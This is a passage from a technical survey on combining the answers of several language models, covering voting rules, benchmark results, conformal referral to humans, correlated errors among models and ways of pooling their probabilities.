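- **The blind dictator** is one of the ten ballots, picked at random, so its accuracy is that of a single agent.
- **The informed dictator** is an extra agent that reads the ten ballots and then decides.
- **The misinformed dictator** does the same with random ballots.

In the earlier five-ballot example of the Schulze rule, a loses only to d, by 3 to 2, while b, c and d each lose a contest by 4 to 1. Minimax therefore elects a. Ranked pairs first accepts the three 4 to 1 victories, which put a above b, b above c and c above d. It then rejects d's victory over a, which would complete a cycle, so it also elects a.

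Zhao and colleagues compared the rules on five criteria, including the familiar ones of independence of irrelevant alternatives and electing the Condorcet winner. The majority criterion requires a rule to elect any option that more than half of the voters rank first. Monotonicity means that moving a winning option up on some ballots can't make it lose. Consistency means that if two separate groups of voters elect the same option, the combined group elects it too.

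The table lists the criteria each method breaks and its average accuracy over the eight models tested. Zhao and colleagues did not classify Bucklin or minimax, so the entries for those methods follow standard results in voting theory. MMLU and ARC-Challenge have four answers per question, and MMLU-Pro has up to ten.

| Method | Criteria it breaks | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
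| Blind dictator | Majority, Condorcet | 64.4% | 35.1% | 80.9% |
| Informed dictator | Not classified | 63.3% | 34.8% | 79.4% |
| Misinformed dictator | Not classified | 47.2% | 20.9% | 55.3% |
| Range voting | Majority, Condorcet | 63.7% | 33.6% | 74.9% |
| Plurality | Independence, Condorcet | 66.6% | 36.1% | 82.5% |
| Bucklin | Consistency, independence, Condorcet | 66.5% | 36.3% | 82.2% |
| Borda count | Majority, independence, Condorcet | 66.4% | 36.5% | 82.1% |
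| Instant-runoff | Monotonicity, consistency, independence, Condorcet | 66.5% | 36.2% | 82.5% |
| Minimax | Consistency, independence | 66.4% | 36.3% | 82.4% |
| Ranked pairs | Consistency, independence | 66.5% | 36.5% | 82.4% |

The six rules from plurality down are within half a point of one another on every benchmark. Rules that break more criteria were not less accurate. Instant-runoff voting, for example, breaks four and did about as well as ranked pairs. This is probably because ten copies of one model rarely produce a close election, and the rules can only pick different winners when the election is close.

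The criteria also assume that voters' preferences stay fixed when the list of options changes. Range voting, for example, satisfies independence under this assumption, but adding an option can change the winner if it changes the scores that a model gives to the others. In *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024), Zhao, Wang and Peng found that irrelevant options easily swayed the rankings of the leading models they tested. The order of the options also had a strong effect, and the models' preferences were often not transitive.

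### Which models gained

The gain depended much more on the model than on the rule. The next table shows the change in accuracy compared with the blind dictator, in percentage points, from the worst to the best of the six rules.

| Model | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +0.4 to +0.7 | +0.8 to +1.8 | +0.6 to +0.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | +0.7 to +1.4 | +0.9 to +3.2 | +3.8 to +5.4 |
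| GLM-4 9B | +2.4 to +3.2 | +2.9 to +4.8 | +2.7 to +3.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | +0.4 to +0.6 | −0.4 to +0.4 | +0.3 to +0.7 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | +0.2 to +0.3 | −0.1 to +0.5 | 0 to +0.5 |
| Qwen1.5 110B | −0.1 to +0.1 | −0.2 to +0.3 | +0.3 to +0.4 |
| GPT-3.5 | +4.7 to +5.1 | +0.6 to +2.6 | +1.0 to +1.3 |
| GPT-4 | +6.3 to +6.9 | +0.4 to +0.9 | +0.2 to +0.4 |

Qwen1.5 110B gained almost nothing, and the other two mid-sized models gained less than a point on every benchmark. Voting among copies of a model can only remove mistakes that vary from copy to copy. Zhao and colleagues ran the two GPT models at a higher temperature, which makes the output more random and may have given voting more of these mistakes to remove. All eight models are now far behind the best models.

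The figures for the smallest models cover only some of the questions, because GEDI discarded a question unless all ten ballots were complete and correctly formatted. Llama 3 8B produced ten valid ballots on 1,946 of 5,700 MMLU questions and 261 of 1,400 MMLU-Pro questions, compared with 5,572 and 1,386 for GPT-4. Range voting had even more formatting failures. On MMLU-Pro, Llama 3 8B and GLM-4 each produced only three complete sets of scores, so GEDI had to use partial sets. Range voting's low averages therefore partly reflect which questions it was scored on and how well small models follow instructions. With GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 3 70B, range voting usually beat a single ballot.

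Counting the ballots also worked better on average than having another agent, the informed dictator, read them. This raised GPT-4's accuracy on MMLU by 6.5 points but hurt several smaller models. The misinformed dictator, which reads random ballots, reduced accuracy on ARC-Challenge from 76.9 to 29.9 percent for GPT-3.5 but only from 92.5 to 87.3 percent for GPT-4, showing how much some models defer to others' opinions.

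### Group size and unreliable voters

Most voting rules needed at least three agents to beat a single ballot. Three is the smallest group in which a majority can outvote a minority. The GPT models did worse with two agents than with one. The Borda count needed a few more agents than the other rules to reach its full accuracy. A single copy of GPT-4 did much better when it gave scores instead of a ranking, so the form of the ballot can matter even without an election.

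The researchers then replaced some of the ten agents with ones that voted at random. Most rules stayed accurate until four of the ten agents were random, and then their accuracy fell towards the 25 percent expected by chance. Plurality compared well with the more elaborate rules, while the informed dictator lost accuracy first. Random votes are a mild test because they spread over all the answers, whereas faulty agents that share an error would all vote for the same wrong answer.

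Ranked rules are more useful when the places below first matter. The Borda count and ranked pairs were better than plurality at keeping the right answer out of last place. *LA-MARRVEL* (2025) describes a system that needs a whole ranking of the genes that might explain a patient's rare disease. The system has a language model rank the genes repeatedly, then combines the lists with ranked pairs. The developers chose this rule partly because it is independent of clones. If a list omits some genes, the program adds them at the end in the order of the initial list, so that order also influences the result.

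In *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025), models rank one another's answers to each question. The combined rankings agreed with human rankings better than any individual model's judgements. The best rule was Kemeny–Young, which picks the ranking that has the fewest pairwise disagreements with the ballots. This test is closer to voting on open-ended text, but it measures agreement with human judges of quality, not whether a group would accept the winning text.

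### Eight rankings from one model

A single model can also supply all the ballots, as it does in self-consistency. In *Ranked Voting based Self-Consistency of Large Language Models*, Wang, Wang and Huang (2025) had the model end each response with a ranking, such as "A > B > D > C", instead of a single answer. They sampled eight responses per question.

They compared instant-runoff voting, the Borda count and a rule they call mean reciprocal rank voting, in which an answer earns 1 point for first place, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on. Suppose three of eight responses rank four answers A > B > C > D, two rank them B > D > C > A, two rank them C > B > D > A and one ranks them D > B > C > A. Plurality chooses A, which has three first places, although the other five responses put it last. All three ranked rules choose B, which is first or second in every response.

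The table shows average accuracy over six tasks. Three are multiple-choice tasks on common sense, school science (ARC-Challenge) and algebra. The other three are called open-ended but have short answers. They involve completing a factual statement, working out a date and unscrambling a word. For these tasks, the model proposes its own candidate answers, usually four or five, and ranks them.

| Model | Majority voting | Instant-runoff | Borda count | Reciprocal rank |
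|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 51.66 | 54.56 | 53.94 | 54.26 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 62.47 | 65.23 | 64.67 | 65.79 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 60.13 | 64.76 | 64.72 | 65.08 |
| Phi-3-4B | 67.73 | 69.34 | 68.63 | 69.53 |
| Phi-3-7B | 71.35 | 72.84 | 72.21 | 72.72 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 70.03 | 71.98 | 71.90 | 72.08 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 68.04 | 71.25 | 70.72 | 71.55 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 73.45 | 75.55 | 75.31 | 75.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 71.36 | 76.30 | 76.21 | 76.69 |
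| GPT-4 | 86.93 | 87.41 | 87.09 | 87.30 |

The ranked rules raised scores by an average of 2.2 to 2.7 points across the ten models. GPT-4, the strongest model, gained at most half a point. The largest gains came on short free answers. With the Borda count, for instance, GPT-3.5's score on unscrambling words rose from 54.5 to 67.7 percent.

The Borda count did worse than majority voting in 11 of the 60 combinations of model and task. Four of these were on dates, three on algebra, three on school science and one on common sense. The largest loss was on dates, where Phi-3-4B fell from 66.1 to 64.0 percent. Reciprocal rank voting did worse than majority voting in five combinations, and instant-runoff voting in none. A plausible explanation is that the lower places in a model's ranking contain little information. The Borda count gives the gap between third and fourth place the same weight as the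 gap between first and second, while reciprocal rank voting gives it a sixth of the weight.

### The rule or the request for a ranking

Ranked voting changes both the prompt and the counting method, so either could explain the gains. Wang and colleagues tested this with LLaMA-3-8B by taking the top answer from a single ranked response. This did not consistently beat an ordinary single response, and it did worse on the factual statements. They concluded that the improvement comes from the voting.

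That test omits the most direct comparison, which would count only the first places in the same eight rankings. Another of their experiments comes close by varying how many candidates each response ranked. On the factual statements, the ranked methods beat ordinary self-consistency even with one candidate per response. All the rules reduce to plurality in that case, so the improvement must come from the new prompt or from chance, not from lower places. On the common-sense questions, the ranked methods needed at least two candidates to beat self-consistency, which suggests that second choices helped there.

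Zhao and colleagues compared plurality with ranked rules on the same ballots, and the averages differed by less than half a point. Much of the improvement on multiple-choice questions therefore probably comes from the prompt. They did not test GEDI on free answers, where ranked voting gained most, so the cause of those gains is unclear. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) calls the gains from ranked self-consistency modest.

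Ranked ballots did not reliably help in debates either. In *Voting or Consensus?*, Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues (2025) had three agents built on Llama 3 8B discuss a question, and varied only how the agents then decided on an answer. Ranked voting beat one vote per agent on only two of six tasks. Approval voting, in which agents can vote for as many answers as they like, failed to produce a decision 59 percent of the time because the agents often approved everything.

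### Acting only when the group is confident

All the rules so far produce a winner even when the voters are probably wrong. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, proposed conformal social choice, a method for deciding whether a system should act on its answer or pass the question to a person. Three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) debate a multiple-choice question for four rounds, and each gives a probability for every answer instead of ranking them. The average of these probabilities, a linear pool with equal weights, is $P(y\mid x)$, the group's probability for answer $y$ to question $x$.

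The next step uses n questions with known answers to set a threshold. For each one, the program computes $s_i=1-P(y_i\mid x_i)$, where $y_i$ is the right answer, so a high score means that the group gave the right answer little probability. For a permitted error rate α, the program sorts these scores and sets $\hat q$ to the one in position $\lceil(n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, counting from the lowest. On a new question, it keeps every answer that is likely enough:

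$$C(x)=\{y: P(y\mid x)\ge 1-\hat q\}$$

With 99 known questions and α = 0.05, $\hat q$ is the 95th-lowest score. If the new question comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. The right answer is therefore in the set at least 95 percent of the time, even if the models' confidence estimates are inaccurate. If the set has one answer, the system acts on it. If it has several, a person receives the shortlist, and if it is empty, a person reviews the whole question.

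The method addresses a problem with debate, which can end with every model supporting the same wrong answer. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 of 4,158 MMLU-Pro test questions, and 469 of those ended in a unanimous wrong answer. Including questions on which the models agreed from the start, the total was 586. With α = 0.05, the final set had more than one answer in 81.9 percent of these cases, so the system would have referred the question to a person. It would also have referred 31.9 percent of the questions on which the models were unanimous and right.

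How often the system can act depends on the subject. In mathematics, the threshold after the last round was 26 percent, and the sets contained 1.01 answers on average. In law, the threshold was 0.3 percent, so even answers the models had almost ruled out stayed in the sets, which contained 6.91 of the ten answers on average. If the system stopped as soon as one answer remained, it would settle only 6.2 percent of the law questions. On those settled before the final round, it was right 90.0 percent of the time, compared with 67.9 percent for a system that stopped when the models agreed. The gain comes from declining hard questions rather than from better reasoning by the models.

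The 95 percent guarantee is an average over all questions at a round chosen in advance. It doesn't apply to only the questions the system acts on, or to stopping as soon as one answer remains. A much simpler rule, to act only when the top answer has at least 95 percent pooled probability, caught 79.4 percent of the unanimous mistakes and needlessly questioned 26.8 percent of the correct decisions. The main advantages of the conformal method are therefore the guarantee and the shortlist. Both require a fixed list of answers, and Wang and colleagues leave open-ended text to future work.

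### Strategic voting by models

If agents represent people with different aims, they may have a reason to misreport their preferences. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem covers deterministic rules that pick one winner from ranked ballots. Under any such rule, if at least three options can win and no voter is a dictator, there is some election in which a voter can get a result they prefer by submitting a false ranking. The theorem does not apply to picking a ballot at random, because that method is not deterministic. A voter's ballot then matters only if it is drawn, so putting anything but their favourite first can only hurt them. In GEDI's tests, picking a ballot at random was one to two points less accurate than the voting rules.

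The theorem shows that such opportunities exist, but not whether a language model would find them. *Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a benchmark of 600 small elections. Each has five voters, three to five options and one of five voting rules: plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant-runoff voting or Copeland's rule. The model receives a ranking to treat as its true preferences, the other four ballots, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order. A program tries every ballot the model could submit, at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals, to check whether any would give it a better result than voting honestly. Exactly half of the elections have at least one such ballot.

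The prompt has four versions, which either ask the model to vote sincerely, ask it to get the best result it can, remind it that honesty matters, or cast it as an expert in voting theory. The scoring separates successful manipulation from insincere ballots that achieve nothing. The paper reports only baselines and has no results for language models. In elections where a voter can improve the result by manipulation, a random valid ballot does so 22 percent of the time, so a model has to beat that figure to show any skill at manipulation. The figure varies by voting rule, from 13 percent under the Borda count to 30 percent under instant-runoff voting.

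Some evidence of strategic misreporting comes from a related problem, matching participants to partners or places using their ranked preferences. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines two matching methods that can reward false rankings. Under the simpler one, the Boston mechanism, agents that misreported got better matches. Under the more complicated one, misreporting often left agents worse off, either because they misunderstood the rules or because they reasoned too elaborately about how to exploit them. The agents knew everyone's full preferences, which real participants seldom do.

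## Shared errors among models, from 2024

Even honest ballots improve an answer only if the voters' mistakes are partly independent. Condorcet's jury theorem makes this precise. Suppose an odd number n of voters choose between two answers, each voter is right with probability p, and their errors are independent. The majority is then right with probability

$$P_n=\sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

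As n grows, the probability that the majority is right tends to 1 if p is above one half and to 0 if p is below it. With five voters and p = 0.6, the chances of exactly three, four and five correct votes are 0.346, 0.259 and 0.078, so the majority is right with probability 0.683. With p = 0.4, that probability is 0.317.

Now suppose that half the time all five voters copy a single draw, which is right with probability 0.6. The majority's accuracy falls to 0.5 × 0.683 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.641. The loss is small with five voters but grows as voters are added. With 101 independent voters, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time, but with this copying, no group of any size can exceed 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6, or 80 percent. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds a similar limit in a model where the members' errors have a common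 source.

### The limit of repeated sampling

Samples from one model are independent once the question is fixed, but they all come from the same distribution. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Planning for Language Models*, proved what happens to a plurality vote as the number of samples N grows. Let $p_1$ be the probability that the model gives the right answer and $p_2,\dots,p_K$ the probabilities of the wrong ones. If $p_1$ is the largest,

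$$\Pr(\text{vote is right})\ \ge\ 1-\sum_{k=2}^{K}e^{-N(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_k})^2}$$

If some wrong answer k is more likely than the right one,

$$\Pr(\text{vote is right})\ \le\ e^{-N(\sqrt{p_k}-\sqrt{p_1})^2}$$

As the number of samples grows, the first bound tends to 1 and the second to 0. If the right answer has probability 0.4 and two wrong answers have 0.3 each, a vote over 500 samples is right at least 94 percent of the time. But if the right answer has probability 0.3 and a wrong answer has 0.5, the vote is right at most 36 percent of the time with 40 samples and at most 0.6 percent with 200. Accuracy on a whole benchmark therefore levels off at the share of questions for which the model's most likely answer is correct.

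Nguyen and colleagues also analysed a vote that adds up scores from a reward model instead of counting samples. With enough samples, the right answer wins if its probability times its average score is larger than that of any other answer. In the last example, average scores of 0.8 for the right answer and 0.4 for the wrong one would be enough, since 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 is more than 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. The method fails if the reward model also gives a high score to the wrong answer that the language model favours.

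### How often models make the same mistake

Using several models helps more than resampling one if the models favour different wrong answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. On Helm, a Stanford leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, the average pair chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random choices among the three wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42.3 and 12.7 percent. One pair on Helm, from Google and the company Writer, matched on 99.87 percent of their shared mistakes, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two models.

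Random choice is a low baseline for shared errors, because some wrong options are more tempting than others, even to careful people. But if most of the models choose the same wrong option, it wins the vote regardless of why they chose it.

Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when their companies and architectures differed. On Helm, agreement on errors was 5.5 percentage points higher for an increase of one standard deviation in one model's accuracy, and 2.2 points higher for models from the same company. On Hugging Face, it was about 1.4 points higher for the same increase in accuracy, 6.6 points higher for a shared company and 7.6 points higher for a shared architecture.

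Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that takes the models' full probabilities into account. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance:

$$\kappa_p=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}$$

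Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the probability that the two models would pick the same option if each drew one at random from its own distribution. $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same probability for two independent models that give the right option as much probability on average as these two do and spread the rest evenly over the wrong options. If two models each give the right option an average probability of 0.8 on questions with four options, $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653, and an observed agreement of 0.8 gives a CAPA of 0.42. CAPA is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical, fully confident ones.

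Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two sets of difficult questions, similarity rose with accuracy. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty doesn't explain the trend. Both studies predate 2026 models, so neither shows whether the trend has continued among the strongest of them.

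Similarity also biases how models judge each other's answers. Without an answer key, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the test, with 51 percent against 41. All nine judges that Goel and colleagues tested favoured models similar to themselves, even after an adjustment for accuracy.

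### How many independent votes a panel is worth

Several papers from 2026 convert error correlations into a number of effective votes. If n voters' errors have equal variance and an average pairwise correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is $(1+(n-1)\rho)/n$ times that of a single voter. Independent voters would achieve the same reduction with

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

members. As n grows, this approaches 1/ρ, so a correlation of 0.4 limits a panel of any size to 2.5 effective votes.

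In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), the judges' errors had a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine judges worth about 2.2 independent votes. The last four judges together added only 0.22 votes. The panel beat its best member by 0.2 percentage points on one dataset and lost to it by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two others. In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026), 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes on questions about whether one sentence follows from another, based on right-or-wrong errors. The same panel was worth 2.3 to 3.8 votes based on errors in the whole distribution of labels.

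The figure is even lower for numerical estimates. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested 15 small models on Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of an unfamiliar quantity. Errors from different models correlated at 0.59, so 30 estimates provided only as much information as 1.65 independent ones. Mistakes in the answer key could cause such a correlation, because good models would all appear wrong on the same questions. But removing the 5.5 percent of questions with suspect answers changed the average shared error by only about 5 percent.

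A panel can still be useful when it amounts to only a few independent votes. In *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check labels for online products, 21 combinations of model and prompt amounted to 2.6 votes, yet the panel outperformed every individual judge. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding a new family helped more than adding a new prompt. The Fermi study found no clear difference between models from the same family and models from different families.

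### Similarity in open-ended text

Free text has no wrong answers to compare, so researchers measure how similar the texts are. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended prompts to more than 70 models and reported detailed results for 25 of the models. Each model answered every prompt 50 times. The researchers used a text encoder to turn the answers into vectors, then compared them by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two Qwen models gave an identical motto for a self-help page.

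The researchers also pooled the 1,250 answers to each prompt and picked out the 50 most similar. These came from about eight models on average, whereas all 50 would have come from one model if the models' answers were completely separate. The researchers warned that an ensemble of different models may therefore not bring real variety.

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued that the original study's baseline was too easy to exceed. That baseline was the similarity between answers to unrelated prompts, about 0.11. Schaeffer and colleagues instead compared answers to the same prompt that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Pairs in the original study still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as these different-idea pairs, so a smaller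 effect remained. The figure of eight models is also ambiguous, because 50 answers drawn at random would come from about 22 models. Neither study measured how varied people's answers are.

Schaeffer and colleagues repeated one prompt, which asked for a metaphor about time, with 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A river appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and a sculptor, the next most common image, in 18.4 percent; some answers offered several metaphors. Across twelve topics, asking for something less obvious cut the most common idea's share of the classifiable answers from 48 percent to about 35 percent, but did not significantly increase the number of different ideas.

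If drafts of a group statement are as concentrated as this, an election among them offers little real choice, whatever the voting rule.

### Mixing models or repeating the best one

Mixture-of-Agents has one model merge the answers of several others. In the original experiments by Wang and colleagues, it did better with answers from six different models than with six samples from one model. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* reports the opposite result on the same benchmark. After adjusting for answer length, merging six samples from WizardLM, the strongest of the six models, won 65.7 percent of comparisons, while merging answers from all six models won 59.1 percent. Qwen1.5-110B merged the answers in both cases. The original paper doesn't name the model that supplied its repeated samples, and using a model weaker than WizardLM could explain the difference.

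The later study also tried 13 mixtures of three small models, one specialised in general knowledge, one in code and one in mathematics. For each subject, six samples from the relevant specialist beat every mixture, but this requires knowing which specialist to use. On a test that combined the subjects without identifying them, the best mixture scored 60.0 percent and six samples from the best all-round model scored 59.7 percent.

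To separate the two influences, the researchers varied the models and the sampling temperature and fitted a line to the results of about 70 mixtures per subject:

$$t=\alpha q+\beta d+\gamma$$

Here t is the score of the merged answers, q is the average accuracy of the models that supplied them, and d is their diversity, measured as an effective number of distinct answers. With q and d in standard deviations, the coefficient on accuracy, α, was 2.6 points for general knowledge, 4.5 for code and 4.7 for mathematics. The coefficient on diversity, β, was 1.8, 1.4 and 2.8. Diversity helped in all three subjects, but accuracy helped more, so adding a different model is worthwhile mainly when it is about as good as the others. After the system had merged 30 samples from one model, adding a second model of similar accuracy raised the score by about 2 points, while adding one that was 5 points weaker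 lowered it by more than 1.5.

### What averaging several small models adds

*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions* (Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues, 2026) studied averages in a setting closer to a public consultation. Five models that run on a single graphics card rated 474 reviews of four London restaurants on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. Three models did the same for 600 reviews of twelve Madrid restaurants. The system averaged each model's ten ratings of a review, then averaged across models and reviews.

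If $v_i^M$ is model M's average rating of restaurant i, the panel's lead for i over j is

$$v_i-v_j=\frac{1}{|\mathcal M|}\sum_{M\in\mathcal M}\left(v_i^M-v_j^M\right)$$

An average of the models' leads can't exceed the largest of them. In London, the restaurant J. Sheekey's lead over The Ivy ranged from −0.017 to 0.077 points across the models, on a scale from 0 to 4, and was 0.037 for the panel. An average can still be more accurate than any single model when the models' errors point in different directions.

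Averaging made the results more repeatable. When the researchers resampled the models' ratings, the London panel kept its winner every time, while the weakest individual model kept its own 86 percent of the time. When they resampled the reviewers instead, the panel kept its London winner only 61 percent of the time, and the five individual models kept theirs 47 to 71 percent of the time. In Madrid, the panel kept its winner 64 percent of the time with thirty ratings per review, and Qwen 3.6 35B kept its own 87 percent of the time with a single rating, though this gap could be due to chance.

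Neither the systems nor the reviewers' own star ratings identified a clear winner in either city. Collecting more reviews would help more than adding models. A restaurant could also keep winning without being the best, because models with the same bias would repeat the same mistake.

### Weighting and choosing the voters

One response to unequal and dependent models is to abandon equal votes. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, proved that when models err independently given the right answer, the best possible rule weights each vote by

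$$w_i=\log\frac{(K-1)\,x_i}{1-x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the model's accuracy and K the number of options. With two options, a model that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.20 and one that is right 60 percent of the time has 0.41, so it takes six of the weaker models to outvote the stronger one.

Estimating accuracy normally requires an answer key, but Ai and colleagues instead use how often the models agree with one another. Their Inverse Surprising Popularity method subtracts from each answer's votes the number expected if the other models had answered differently. With two options, this amounts to giving more weight to models that usually agree with the rest. For example, if two models are always right and two guess at random, plurality voting ties when both guessers choose the wrong answer. The new method picks the right answer because the two perfect models agree with the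 others more often.

They tested the methods on GPT-4o and three smaller models. The UltraFeedback task is to choose the better of two answers, MMLU is a set of exam questions, and the ARMMAN task is to predict which women will drop out of a telephone health programme. The weights in the third row come from the formula, with accuracies estimated from agreement.

| Method | UltraFeedback | MMLU | ARMMAN |
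|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 72.2% | 89.3% | 85.2% |
| Inverse Surprising Popularity | 73.3% | 90.0% | 85.8% |
| Estimated best weights | 73.7% | 90.4% | 85.8% |
| Best single model | 73.1% | 91.0% | 85.3% |

The gains over majority voting are small but consistent. On MMLU, the best single model still did better than any combination, but identifying that model requires some questions with known answers. Adding four weaker models lowered accuracy on MMLU to 87.2 percent with majority voting and to about 88.6 percent with the weighted votes.

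As with Smoothie, relying on agreement among models is risky when they share errors. Ai and colleagues extended their theorems beyond independent errors and separately tested MMLU questions where at least two of the four models chose the same wrong answer. The estimated weights raised accuracy on these questions from 17.2 to only 24.8 percent.

Another response is to change who votes. In the study of 32 judges, replacing at most two members was enough to find panels that were both more accurate and more independent. A system can also change how many votes it requires. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* fits a model of shared errors to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks. It then uses this model to choose how many approvals a committee should require, depending on whether accepting a bad case or rejecting a good one does more harm.

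## Averaging or multiplying the models' probabilities, from 2024

A vote on finished answers uses only the texts or rankings that the models produce. A program can also combine the models' probabilities while they write, and so produce a text that none of them would have written alone. Most such systems average the probabilities one token at a time. Research from 2026 suggests that multiplying them often works better, and that the results also depend on whether the program combines probabilities for single tokens or for whole texts.

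### Models that split text differently

Different models have different vocabularies, so their lists of token probabilities don't line up. Hao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Collaboration of Multi-Language Models based on Minimal Complete Semantic Units*, give the example of the word "Llama", which one model might split into "Lla" and "ma" and another into "Ll" and "ama". If both models expect this word next, one puts its probability on "Lla" and the other on "Ll".

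*Breaking the Ceiling of the LLM Community* (2024) introduced GaC, a simple way to average the probabilities of models with different vocabularies. GaC puts every model's tokens into one list. At each step, it copies each model's probabilities into that list, averages them and draws a token. Each model then converts that token into its own vocabulary before the next step.

The merged list lines up the tokens that the models share, but "Lla" and "Ll" remain separate entries. Suppose both models give "Llama" a probability of 0.6 and "Alpaca", which is a single token in both, a probability of 0.4. The average is 0.3 for "Lla", 0.3 for "Ll" and 0.4 for "Alpaca". A program that always takes the most probable token would choose "Alpaca", although both models favour "Llama". Nearly identical statements split the vote in the same way under plurality voting.

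UniTE, also from 2024, saves computation by merging only the most probable tokens from each model. According to *LLMBoost* (2025), UniTE also includes a step that picks compatible models. DeePEn describes every token by its relation to anchor tokens that the vocabularies share. This puts all the models' probabilities in a common space, where it averages them. Hao and colleagues object that such conversions take extra computation and introduce noise.

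Their own method combines the models' probabilities for whole words. If a model's next token is only a fragment, the model keeps generating until it has a complete word, and the program multiplies the fragments' probabilities to get the word's probability. This adds little work, because about 90 percent of common English words are single tokens. The method also leaves out any model whose probabilities are far from the others', unless all the models' probabilities are far apart.

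Hao and colleagues tested the new method with three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On four sets of maths problems, it scored 83.4 percent on average, against 82.1 for both DeePEn and the best single model, and 81.7 for GaC. On four sets of common-sense questions, it scored 79.8 percent, against 77.6 for DeePEn, 77.3 for GaC and 76.7 for the best single model. In one example, combining two models gave the right answer to a problem, but adding a third made the answer wrong.

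Chan and colleagues go below tokens to bytes, the small units in which computers store text. An English letter takes one byte, so every way of splitting a word produces the same bytes. The probability of a byte string x is the sum over all the token sequences that spell it:

$$p(x)=\sum_{y\,\text{ spells }\,x}p(y)$$

In the example, both models now give "L" a probability of 0.6, so the program can detect that they agree. The sum has too many terms to compute exactly, so the program follows only the most probable token sequences. Working in bytes is also slow, because most tokens are several bytes long.

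### From the minimum to the maximum

The linear pool (a weighted average) and the product pool belong to a single family, the generalised means. With weights $w_k$ that sum to one and a parameter τ, the pooled probability of a text x is

$$\Phi(x)=\frac1Z\left(\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\,p_k(x)^{\tau}\right)^{1/\tau}$$

where Z makes the probabilities sum to one. Apart from Z and the choice of weights, this is the formula that Bakker and colleagues used for social welfare, with probabilities in place of utilities and τ = 1 − α. The product therefore corresponds to Nash welfare and the minimum to egalitarian welfare.

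Suppose one model gives three texts probabilities of 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.05, 0.25 and 0.70. With equal weights, the pools are:

| τ | Pool | Text a | Text b | Text c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −∞ | Minimum | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.14 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 0.21 | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| 0 | Product | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | Average | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| 2 | Quadratic mean | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
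| +∞ | Maximum | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.42 |

Neither model gives text b its highest probability, but both give it a fairly high one. Text b wins under the product and the other pools with a lower τ, and comes last under the average and the pools with a higher τ. When τ is zero or negative, a text has zero probability in the pool if any model gives it zero probability. When τ is positive, this happens only if every model does.

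Chan and colleagues prove that each of these pools is as close as possible to its members by some measure of distance. The product pool minimises

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k\sum_x\Phi(x)\log\frac{\Phi(x)}{p_k(x)}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from Φ to $p_k$, which is large when the pool often produces texts that model k almost never produces. The linear pool minimises the same expression with Φ and $p_k$ swapped. The swapped divergence is large when the pool rarely produces texts that model k produces often.

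Multiplying the probabilities helps only if the models overlap more on right answers than on wrong ones. Compared with averaging, it raises the probability of text b from 0.25 to 0.40 and lowers that of text a from 0.375 to 0.30, so it helps if b is right and hurts if a is right. When models share an error, the product can therefore do worse than the average.

### The ceiling on averaging

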